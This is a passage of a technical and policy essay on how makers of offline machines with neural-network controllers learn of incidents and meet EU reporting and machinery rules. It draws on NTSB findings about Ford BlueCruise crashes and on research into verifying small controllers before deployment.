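Police removed the airbag modules and read them without Ford's help, but those modules don't record whether BlueCruise is on. The investigators needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two modules. For the driver-monitoring module, Ford used a tool that is not on sale and worked with the module's supplier. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that the cars were in BlueCruise mode. Nobody knows why the BlueCruise module in San Antonio recorded nothing. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived.

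The data the investigators did retrieve were partly misleading. Both driver-monitoring modules had rated the driver as attentive. But in San Antonio the driver had looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds, in three short glances. In Philadelphia the module recorded a steady gaze at the road, but its photograph showed the driver holding a dark object. When the investigators repeated the situation in a similar car, the system classified looking at a phone held above the steering wheel as looking at the road. Because the log showed what the system had computed, the investigators needed the photograph and their own test to find out that it could be wrong.

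Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on 8 March, 13 days after it happened, because the driver had written about it in an online forum that Ford's staff read. Ford obtained the police report the next day and reported the crash to NHTSA. It learned of the Philadelphia crash on 4 April, 32 days after it happened. The driver had told the police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, and the police thought this worth pursuing. A state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise, and the NTSB then contacted Ford.

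Both cars had a wireless connection, and both had sent data to Ford on the evening of the crash or the night before. Ford had designed the two telematics programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, and neither transmitted whether an airbag had fired. The 911 Assist call in Philadelphia did include the state of the airbags and seat belts, but not whether BlueCruise was on. The call took several attempts and about seven minutes to complete, and the NTSB couldn't confirm that the city's emergency services received it. 911 Assist also works only if the driver has switched it on and paired a phone with it.

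Ford submitted 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Of these, 16 came from drivers or their representatives, and only two list telematics as the source. One of those two concerned a test of a system still in development. In the other, according to its description, the driver reported the crash.

The NTSB recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify their maker of every crash the maker must report. It also wants crash recorders to store whether the Level 2 system was available and switched on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The NTSB asked for similar recordings in 2017, and NHTSA dropped a plan to work on such a rule in 2025. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford cover driver monitoring, automatic braking and speed limits, but not telematics.

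Two crashes are a small sample, and both were fatal, so police investigated them thoroughly. Ford might never have learned of a crash that caused only a broken arm and that nobody described on a forum. The case is a warning to makers of isolated devices that adding a connection may not tell them about incidents. If the pump company adds a radio to read water use for billing, it will know each farm's consumption to the litre but won't learn about pressure surges. The daily 12-byte message would be more useful for detecting them because it includes the highest pressure and the number of fallbacks.

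### Lamps, labels and telephone calls

Without any connection, the company has to make each step easier for people. The flashing lamp that signals a fallback helps the farmer notice a problem and suspect the controller, and a small display could add a code. Six digits can encode 20 software versions, 50 causes and the 26 weeks since the last visit, including a check digit to catch misreadings (20 × 50 × 26 × 10 = 260,000 combinations out of a million). The farmer reads the code out over the telephone, so the company learns the version, cause and week without sending anybody.

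The display must be readable on a broken machine. After the San Antonio crash, the NTSB could not retrieve the older fault codes from the Honda because its gear selector had jammed in drive. Electronic paper would suit the pump, since it keeps its last image without power. The display should also show which controller is running. Both Ford drivers gave poor accounts of what had happened, but both could tell the police that the automation was on. A farmer can't tell that a neural network is running the pump unless something on the housing shows it. All of this should work from the day of delivery without setup, unlike 911 Assist.

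The label beside the lamp mainly helps with the third step, contacting the company. It stays with the pump when the farm gets a new owner, which a manual often doesn't. Besides the phone number, it can give the pump's serial number and list the problems the company wants reported, such as a burst pipe, a flooded field or a motor that runs when the well is dry. A web address alone would be a poor choice on a farm without mobile coverage.

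Technicians can find unreported incidents if asking about them is part of their job. At each visit they should ask about repairs made since the previous visit, because a local plumber may have replaced a burst pipe in spring without telling anyone. They should also copy the log before they repair or restart anything. The company needs a rule that technicians pass on these answers within days. NHTSA's definition of notice includes spoken information from inside the company, so a pump maker that used the same definition would have notice as soon as a technician heard about the pipe.

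Together these measures could raise the product considerably. Suppose, again with invented values, that the lamp raises the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.7, the label raises the third to 0.5, and the code and the stored capture raise the fourth to 0.9. The product is then 25 per cent. The lamp helps only with incidents that the pump detects. For the others, the product is 4.5 per cent. If the pump detects half of all incidents, the average is about 15 per cent, ten times the original figure. Ten confirmed reports would then take 28 days, compared with 39 days for the logs.

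Owner registration lets the company ask about faults instead of waiting for calls. Even without a lamp or a label, it can expect a first confirmed report after 28 days, when the fleet has had about 67 faults. About 33 of these have left damage that a farmer noticed. If the company then writes to all owners to ask about burst pipes and flooded fields, and 40 per cent reply, it hears of 13 of them. The farmers don't have to suspect the controller, which is the least likely step in an ordinary report. If pipes also burst from age on 2 per cent of farms a year, the company gets about six replies about those. They will come from farms with both high and low wells, whereas the 13 will all come from farms with low wells. The company needs to know who owns the pumps, so it should register owners at installation and let technicians correct the list at each visit.

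### A reporting system open to users

A farmer may distrust the company, or the company may no longer exist. In medicine and transport, authorities address such problems by running adverse-event systems, which collect reports of harm in one place. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose such a system for AI, mainly for large general-purpose models, whose risks may become apparent only in use. They argue that developers know more about these risks than regulators do, and that mandatory reports would narrow the gap. They also warn that broad or vague duties can discourage reporters or swamp the system with poor data. They would therefore start by requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary.

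Their proposal lists six things that the designer of such a system has to specify. For pumps, the answers might look like this:

| What the designer specifies | Possible rule for pumps |
|---|---|
| Events | Compulsory for injuries and for damage to other people's land, voluntary for burst pipes and ruined motors |
| Information and process | Serial number, six-digit code, date and a short description, by telephone, post or web |
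| Reporters | Compulsory for makers, dealers and technicians, voluntary for owners and neighbours |
| Timeline | Five days after learning of the event |
| Sharing | Public counts by model and software version, with the hours run |
| Penalties and protections | Fines for makers and dealers who withhold reports, and no loss of guarantee for owners who report |

The argument that makers should report incidents because they know more than regulators is weaker for offline machines. The maker of an isolated pump knows its design and tests better than any regulator, but knows as little as the regulator about last month's incidents. A reporting duty on the maker alone would therefore produce few reports. The duty has to include people who see the machine, such as dealers and technicians. Voluntary reports from owners also matter more than they would for a chatbot whose developer keeps the conversations.

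A central system would still have an advantage over a telephone line at each company. If three makers buy the same pressure sensor and each receives two complaints, only somebody who sees all six is likely to suspect the sensor. The central system would also keep working if one of the makers went bankrupt.

The car data suggest that an incident reporting scheme is hard to run well. Anyone can report a safety problem to NHTSA, but only two of Ford's 35 reports came from that source. IIHS (2026), a US research institute, used NHTSA's data to study driverless cars but had to exclude 25 per cent of the records because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving or there had been no crash. It also asks NHTSA to collect the distance driven. For pumps, the equivalent would be the running hours in the logs.

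### A control fault or an old pipe

Many users can't tell a control fault from ordinary wear. A pipe that bursts because the network ran the motor too fast looks much like one that bursts because it is 30 years old. If the maker asks farmers to report control faults, most will report nothing, and some will blame the controller for every leak.

The reporting system can avoid this by collecting reports of damage and leaving the diagnosis to the company. NHTSA does the same with cars. In its order, the agency defines a crash by a physical impact and accepts unverified allegations, because it wants reports "while the evidence is still fresh". The drawback is that many reports are irrelevant. Ford considers only 8 to 14 per cent of the incidents it hears about potentially relevant to the order.

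For the pumps, the proportion of damage reports that concern the controller depends on how common the fault is. Pipes that burst from age cause about 200 cases of damage a year across the fleet, or 0.55 a day. The fault that occurs once per 100,000 hours causes visible damage 1.2 times a day, so about two thirds of the reports would concern the controller. If the fault were ten times rarer, fewer than one in five would. A clerk could sort most of the reports by asking for the code on the display, and a technician could check the rest against the log.

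The objection is much stronger when the damage is ordinary wear. A controller that ruins bearings at normal pressure does not turn on the lamp, and the farmer who replaces a bearing has no incident to report. The company may still notice the damage in its sales of spare parts if it asks for the pump's serial number with every order. Suppose that 5,000 pumps run the old version and 5,000 run the new one, and that farmers replace bearings each year on 5 per cent of the old-version pumps and 10 per cent of the new-version pumps. After two months, the company would have sold about 42 bearings for the old version and 83 for the new, a difference of nearly four standard deviations.

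## What the law requires of devices that cannot report

A company that sells its pumps in the European Union has legal duties to keep records, watch its products and report certain events. They come from three laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, the Cyber Resilience Act concerns the security of products that exchange data, and the Machinery Regulation concerns the safety of machines. All three take effect in stages:

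| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: main duties for high-risk uses on a list, such as water supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

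The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these AI Act duties by 12 to 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

### When a learned controller is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A learned controller inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law requires the product to undergo an outside assessment or meet strict standards instead. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what could happen if it fails. For example, a network that helps a household gas appliance burn efficiently is meant to save gas, which is not a safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could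 cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

The same draft lists irrigation optimisation among the systems that are not safety components, but a footnote adds that such a system may still be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. The network that controls the pump can burst a pipe and flood a field, so the footnote describes it better than the example does.

Most pumps are not on the high-risk list because they don't need an outside assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* names six categories of machinery that need one. Two of them involve machine learning, and both cover only systems that ensure a safety function. The pump's network sets the motor speed, while fixed limits, a backup controller and a relief valve keep the pump safe, so the pump is probably not high-risk. If the company replaced the fixed pressure limit with a trained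 network that recognises trouble and stops the motor, the pump probably would be high-risk.

The law thus attaches heavier duties to the network that guards the pump than to the one that runs it. This is reasonable when the guard is good, because safety then depends on it, but less reasonable when the guard is poor.

Both categories also require "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and nobody has settled whether a network with fixed weights has it. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the network evolved during training. But the regulation's references to a "learning phase" better fit a machine that keeps learning after sale. The Commission plans to publish a guide in the last quarter of 2026, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists only draft chapters so far. Until the guide appears, a company with a trained guard should assume that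 the rules cover the guard.

A pump could also be high-risk because of how it is used. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, though McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says this category is narrow and has several conditions. A pump that supplies a town might qualify, but one that waters a single farm almost certainly would not.

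### Machinery moves out of the AI Act

The AI Act originally applied directly to high-risk machinery. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a group of products, including cars and aircraft, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management (17), keeping logs (19), monitoring after sale (72) and serious incidents (73).

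Article 26 is not among the four. It obliges deployers, who use an AI system in their work, to tell the provider about a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this as a duty to do so within 24 hours. A farmer who uses an offline pump is a deployer, and is often the only person who knows that an incident has happened. Unless the Commission or national governments create this duty in another way, the makers of offline machines will lose the part of the Act that would have helped them most.

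The AI Act still applies directly to gas appliances, but a householder with a boiler is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting physical harm.

If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A boiler maker whose controller uses a mediocre neural network therefore has a reason to delay replacing it with a better one.

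### Logs that nobody controls

The wording of the AI Act matters for machinery too, because the Commission has to reflect it in the new rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole Act as it now stands. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same for logs under their control.

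The Act doesn't define control, and it isn't obvious who controls a log inside a pump. The farmer owns the pump but has no software to read the log, and the company, which has the software, reaches the log only twice a year. Between visits, each could argue that the log is under the other's control, and then nobody would have to keep it.

A better test is who decides what happens to the log. The company chose the size of the memory, what the pump overwrites and who holds the key, so it controls the log in every respect except physical possession. Even under the narrower reading, the pump must be able to record events, because Article 12 has no exception for logs outside the maker's control. Once a technician has copied a log to a laptop, the company clearly controls that copy.

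The pump's ability to meet the six-month minimum also depends on what it logs. Its memory can hold six months of hourly summaries, but not six months of complete records of every pass through the control loop.

### Fifteen days from awareness

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but not near misses, to the authorities. Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

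For property, the European Commission suggests that damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and that the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. If a €2,000 pipe bursts and costs €150 to repair, the damage could meet both tests. If a high-risk pump had the fault from the earlier calculations, which causes visible damage 1.2 times a day across the fleet, the company might have to file more than 400 reports a year.

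The provider must report immediately, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is ten days for a death and two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. All these periods start when somebody becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a pipe bursts on 1 June:

| How the company finds out | When it finds out | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| Radio message | 1 June | 16 June |
| Log at the next visit, after an average wait | 31 August | 15 September |
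| Nobody tells it | Never | None |

The company can comply in all three cases. For any single incident, a maker that cannot learn of it has lighter duties, as it would under NHTSA's order for carmakers.

The duty to monitor makes it hard to rely on this. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime. A company does not meet this requirement if it only waits for people to call about problems, or if it leaves copied logs unread on a technician's laptop. The European Commission also names early warning as the first aim of incident reporting, and a report that arrives 106 days after a pipe burst does not serve that aim.

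Article 72 is less strict about how much monitoring is required. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, the data may come from deployers or other sources, and there is no set interval for collecting it. Reading each irrigation pump's log twice a year would probably be enough. A maker that can't reach its devices would need a substitute, such as writing to owners regularly or reading the logs of a sample of devices it can reach. The EU has dropped its plan for a binding monitoring template. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and could use that guidance to explain what makers of offline devices should do.

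Article 73 is also unclear about whose awareness counts. The period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The reference to the deployer may cover only cases where the deployer has to report because the provider can't be reached. If it applies more widely, the 15 days begin when the farmer sees the flood, and a company that hears about it three weeks later has already missed the deadline. The Commission's draft doesn't resolve this or define awareness.

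The law is better read as excusing a maker for missing a deadline it could not have known about, but not for failing to build a way of finding out. This will be hard to enforce because an authority can easily show that a report was late, but to show that the maker should have known sooner, it has to argue that the monitoring plan was inadequate.

Article 73 also affects repairs. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause. The Commission's draft lists software updates and modified log files as examples. A technician who finds a burst pipe should therefore copy the log and let the company notify the authorities before installing a fix. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, but the company would need far longer to install a fix at its regular visits.

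Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In practice, it covers nothing before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### A service port counts as a connection

The reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act have already begun, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users, so the pump company needs its list of owners. These duties also cover products it sold before the Act applied. They too begin when the maker becomes aware of the problem, so it may never have to report an attack on a pump that nobody inspects.

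The Act covers only security. The network that runs the motor too fast at low water is dangerous, but the company does not have to report it under this law because no attacker is involved.

Whether the pump falls under the Act depends on its service port. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that the Act covers a product only if its intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes connecting, directly or indirectly, to a network or another device. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises the Commission's answers, lists USB and Ethernet among the physical connections. The company intends technicians to plug in a laptop, copy logs and install firmware, so the Act almost certainly covers the pump, even though the pump never joins a network.

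According to Sorena's *Scope and products with digital elements*, the Commission puts offline dishwashers, toys and electric toothbrushes outside the Cyber Resilience Act even though they contain firmware. A sealed controller without a port or radio would also be outside it. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's July 2026 guidance is not binding, so courts may draw the line elsewhere.

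From December 2027 the company must correct vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. A fix that waits half a year for a technician will be hard to reconcile with "without delay". Posting updates on memory sticks would be easier to defend. A maker could escape these duties by leaving out the port, but then it couldn't repair any fault. That would be foolish for a pump, though it might look like a way to save money on a cheap sealed device.

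### Five years of versions and one year of decisions

The Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies to the pump whether or not its network is high-risk. It requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. A machine must be able to show at all times which safety-relevant software it is running, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. It must also keep a log of interventions and of new safety software for five years after each upload. With two updates a year, the log comes to ten 32-byte entries, which the pump can easily store.

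Machines with self-evolving behaviour must meet three more requirements. They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The memory needed to record decisions depends on what counts as a decision. If each check of whether to let the motor run counts, a guard running at 100 Hz fills 101 GB a year with 32-byte records. If only switches to the backup count, three a day fill 35 kB a year. The regulation doesn't specify which definition applies. A pump with 256 kB of memory can hold only the smaller record unless it has a memory card.

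The "at all times" requirement is difficult for offline devices to meet. A technician can drive to a service-only pump on any day, so the company can always correct it, though slowly. A learning safety system in a sealed device that nobody can change would probably not comply, unless an automatic return to tested weights counts as a correction. The regulation also forbids machines from changing their own settings or rules where this could create a hazard. A pump that only adjusts its sensor calibration within limits the company has tested is much easier to defend than one that retrains its network.

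None of these records guarantees that anyone learns of a fault. The regulation requires them only so that makers can prove that their machines comply when an authority asks and gives its reasons. Makers must test samples of machines on the market and keep a register of complaints, but only where the risks make this appropriate. They must correct, withdraw or recall a machine immediately, but only once they have reason to believe that it breaks the rules.

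### The pump at each grade of reachability

The table is for a pump with a trained guard that counts as self-evolving, so all three laws apply in full. The column on AI Act duties depends on the Commission copying those duties into machinery law without much change. A pump guarded only by fixed limits has just the duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and the general machinery rules.

| Grade | AI Act duties, through machinery law by August 2028 | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation |
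|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously connected | The company holds the logs, and the 15 days start soon after the incident | In scope, with updates over the network | The company can correct the pump at any hour |
| Intermittently connected | The 15 days start after the next contact | In scope, with updates at the next contact | The company can correct the pump at the next contact |
| Service-only | Control of the logs is disputed between visits, and the 15 days may start six months late | In scope because of the port, with updates by technician or memory stick | A technician can correct the pump, which must store its own records until then |
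| Unreachable | The company never holds the logs, and the 15 days start only if somebody tells it | Out of scope without any data connection | Nobody can correct the pump, so a learning guard would hardly comply |

From top to bottom, the reporting deadlines get looser and the requirement to be able to correct the machine gets harder to meet. So a maker of an unreachable device can have almost nothing to report and still be unable to sell it legally with a learning guard.

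### Cost, privacy and a minimum channel

Makers object mainly to the burden. Four European associations, for construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials handling, asked the EU to postpone the machinery rules on self-evolving systems, IBF Solutions reports. The European Parliament and Council have partly accepted the general complaint. In the Omnibus, they acknowledge that complying with the AI Act has been a heavier burden than expected, and they allow small firms simpler documentation. The bodies that carry out the outside assessments agree in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) to assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. This is cheaper, but an assessor who looks only at the guard may pay too little attention to the pressure sensor it relies on.

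Data protection is a more limited objection. EU privacy law still applies under the AI Act, but the company needs only pressures, fallbacks and software versions to find faults, not a detailed record of activity on the farm. The Machinery Regulation requires its records only as proof for authorities, so the company should also get the farmer's agreement in the service contract to use the log to look for faults.

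When the Commission writes the new machinery rules, it could close the gap in the deadlines by requiring every high-risk machine to have at least one channel through which news of a serious incident reaches the maker within a fixed time. The maker could choose the channel. Unlike Consumer Reports' proposal for cars, this rule would give makers no reason to leave out a transmitter.

The cost objection is strongest against a rule that requires a radio in every machine. For an irrigation pump, a telephone number on the housing, a list of owners and a yearly letter would be proportionate. The rule should require more where people could die, but even then the maker could start by fitting transmitters to a sample. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pumps, chosen at random, had a satellite transmitter, the company would learn of ten cases of the fault in about 42 days, roughly as fast as by reading every log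 at the regular visits. Assuming each transmitter and its subscription cost €300, this would add €30 to the price of every pump.

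## Whether testing before deployment can replace monitoring after it

A maker could save the cost of transmitters, owner lists and yearly letters if it tested a controller so thoroughly before sale that it had nothing left to learn from the field. The argument for relying on tests has four premises:

1. The maker can state the operating conditions in advance.
2. The controller on the device is exactly the one the maker tested.
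3. The maker can gather enough evidence before release.
4. Conditions on the device stay within those tested.

If all four hold, the maker already knows how the controller will behave, and monitoring adds little.

Testing cannot replace monitoring for a large language model, which accepts any text and has billions of weights, but a small controller is far easier to examine. The pump's network is fixed, so the same readings always produce the same command. If it takes its four sensor readings as 8-bit numbers, there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A desktop computer that tests ten million inputs a second can list the command for every one in about seven minutes. Searching that list for high motor speeds at low water levels might well have exposed the faulty version.

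The list doesn't show how the pressure develops over the next few seconds, because each command changes the next reading. To find that out, the company has to run the network together with a model of the pump, the pipes and the well.

### Networks of a few kilobytes

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) tested how small a network can be and still pass such a check. They trained networks for two machines, a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor that flies to a given point and hovers there. Each network has two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons and runs 50 or 100 times a second.

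They found the weights with an evolution strategy. The program starts with weights θ, draws a random change ζ_s, and simulates two networks, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. The two get scores h_s⁺ and h_s⁻, which rise with good control and fall when the simulated machine breaks a safety limit. After t/2 such pairs, the program moves the weights towards the better network of each pair:

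θ ← θ + (α/t) Σ (h_s⁺ − h_s⁻) ζ_s,

where α sets the size of the step.

Statistical model checking then tests the network on random scenarios. Each scenario has a starting state drawn from a stated region and a series of random disturbances. The program simulates the scenario and records a failure if the network breaks a safety limit or scores below a promised minimum. Failed scenarios go into the training set, and training resumes. If the network passes enough scenarios in a row, the program counts it as verified, enlarges the region of starting states and tests again.

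The resulting guarantee is that, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the network fails in at most a fraction ε of the scenarios. Cao and colleagues set both δ and ε to 1 per cent.

They compared the evolution strategy with reinforcement learning. They also tried each method with a conventional linear controller, to whose commands the network only adds a correction. Each method had ten attempts per machine, with five network sizes at two speeds:

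| Training method | Verified for the cart | Verified for the quadrotor | Best verified networks on the real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Balanced the pole and completed the flight course |
| Evolution strategy with linear controller | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Cart kept oscillating at 100 Hz, quadrotor crashed at both speeds |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Cart was very unstable |
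| Reinforcement learning with linear controller | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Cart kept oscillating |

The networks take up 0.5 to 7.5 kB of flash memory and at most 304 bytes of RAM. One computation takes 10 to 259 microseconds, less than 2.6 per cent of the control period, and the time varies by less than 25 nanoseconds. These figures come from a Nordic nRF54L15, a 128 MHz microcontroller that controlled neither machine. The quadrotor used an STM32F427 microcontroller with 256 kB of RAM. The cart used a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small but complete computer, so only the quadrotor flights are evidence that a verified network can control a real machine from a microcontroller.

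The quadrotor crashes are the most informative result because an engineer who relied on the simulator tests would have chosen the networks that crashed. On average, the networks with the linear controller had done better than the plain ones on every measure in the quadrotor simulations. They had also flown better in a second, more detailed simulator that used the manufacturer's model of the drone. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which they had derived from an approximate model that did not match the real drone. Their guarantee applied to the simulator, and they say its validity in the real world depends on how faithful the simulation is.

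### How many clean runs are enough

The number of test runs follows from a short calculation. If a network fails in a fraction ε of all scenarios, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this chance to be no larger than δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, n is 459. To support a failure rate under 0.1 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, the tester needs

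ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,905

runs without a single failure. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, which introduced this combination of training and checking, report well over 1,000 consecutive runs for the 1 per cent guarantee, so their procedure is stricter than the formula requires. They also applied the safety part of the check to 25 published controllers for simulated walking and hopping robots, and only six passed.

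Testing one network after another until one passes weakens the guarantee. Suppose training produces 20 networks in turn, each just worse than the 1 per cent limit. Each has a 1 per cent chance of passing 459 runs by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 18 per cent. A longer test, at 99.9 per cent confidence, would reduce that chance to 2 per cent, which is a good reason to use it.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent can still be far too high. If each simulated run of the pump covers one hour, 6,905 clean runs are compatible with one failure per 1,000 hours on each pump, or ten failures an hour across the fleet of 10,000. Ruling out one failure per 100,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence takes 300,000 clean hours, which are easy to collect in simulation. A program that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processor cores would simulate them in 18 minutes.

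On real pumps, 300,000 hours means running 100 of them day and night for 125 days, which is expensive but possible. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives the same rule for software in general, with 3 × 10ˣ hours without a failure for a limit of one failure in 10ˣ hours. However, even a controller that fails once per million hours has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure during the test. After one failure, the company needs about 474,000 hours in total, or 198 days with the same 100 pumps. A test stand that closes valves ten times as often as a farmer would can shorten the test, but only for faults triggered by closing valves.

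Testing before release cannot show that a controller meets stricter limits. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels, and the second level extends down to one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30 million hours without such a failure, or 125 days of running the whole fleet of 10,000 pumps. By then the company has sold the pumps, and the evidence comes from the field. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) makes the general point that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate.

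### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification can prove that a controller is safe for every state in a region, including states that random sampling would almost never find. The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states, which for a pump might be all pressures between 2 and 4 bar at all water levels between 5 and 30 metres. A program then computes a set that must contain every state the pump could be in one step later, though it may also include a few the pump could not reach. The program repeats this for each later step. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, such as a pressure above 8 bar, no run from the starting set can reach one within the steps computed.

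The extra size accumulates with each step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, therefore describes such tools as limited to a finite period. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) overcame this limit for a car-following task in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Within 200 steps the new sets lay inside the earlier ones, so no later step could add a new state, and the proof holds for all time.

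They also developed a way to repair a controller that fails the analysis. Their controllers divide the possible readings into cells and give one fixed command in each. When the analysis reaches an unsafe state, the program works backwards to the last moment when a different command would have helped, and changes the command only in the cells involved. For the car-following task, the program repaired and certified all five controllers, in 19 seconds on average, without advance information about which states would inevitably lead to a crash.

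In another example from Kresse and colleagues, a controller for a simulated car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 random runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, was enough to certify the controller. They note that the violation may have been a real but rare behaviour or only a result of the oversized sets. The 1,000 clean runs cannot show which, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent.

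So far this works only for systems that a few numbers can describe. The pump, with its four readings, might qualify, but a drone that also has to track its position, tilt and speeds is much harder. Kresse and colleagues call handling more dimensions the most important open challenge.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verification tool, rightly argues that safety-critical controllers need guarantees that testing alone cannot give. But a proof also depends on a model of the machine. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) tested three controllers on a real quadrotor in wind from a powerful fan. One was a linear controller with a mathematical certificate of stability, which was valid for a simplified model of the drone without wind. The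 other two were neural networks with only a statistical guarantee. The linear controller failed, and both networks completed the course.

### The same network on the chip

With planning, the maker can ensure that the controller on the device is the one it tested. Cao and colleagues warn that compressing a network after verification invalidates the guarantee. This applies to pruning (removing weights) and distillation (training a smaller network to imitate the larger one) as well as quantisation, because each produces a different function.

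The simplest remedy is to leave the weights unquantised. The pump's 3,000 weights would then take up 12 kB instead of 3 kB, and its chip can probably spare the memory. If the company needs the smaller version, it should quantise first and verify afterwards. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that verifying a quantised network is in most cases no harder in principle than verifying one with exact numbers, though most current tools are still built for exact numbers.

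Even an uncompressed network behaves slightly differently on a chip than in a proof, because the chip rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function common in neural networks that should never fall as its input rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to about 0.9374999 at 15.000003. An error of this size would not cause physical damage, but rounding differences can add up over a whole network, and they are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs. Manino and colleagues therefore tested eight tools that analyse the program code itself on 912 small programs with known answers. On average, a tool gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent.

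*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the result can depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which may change from run to run when many processors share the work. This is a smaller problem on a microcontroller with one core and a fixed program, because it adds the numbers in the same order every time.

A pump maker can also check the chip directly by feeding the same inputs to the chip and to the network it verified, then comparing the commands. At 250 microseconds per input, about what the largest networks of Cao and colleagues needed, ten chips would get through all 4.3 billion inputs in about 30 hours, and the maker would not need a separate argument about rounding. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that moving a network to different hardware can break a guarantee, so the company would have to repeat the comparison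 if a shortage forced it to switch to another chip. The method works only for networks with few inputs and no internal memory. A drone controller with twelve 8-bit inputs has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible input combinations, so its maker can compare only a sample.

The second premise can therefore be made true for a frozen network. If a pump retrains its own network, the premise stops being true at the first update.

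### Conditions that nobody listed

Every guarantee described so far covers a set of conditions that a person has to specify. Curcio and colleagues automate part of this. Their program starts from a small region of states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable. It then expands the region in one direction at a time, retrains and verifies the network, and keeps the larger region if the network passes. If it fails, the program returns to the last verified region and tries another direction.

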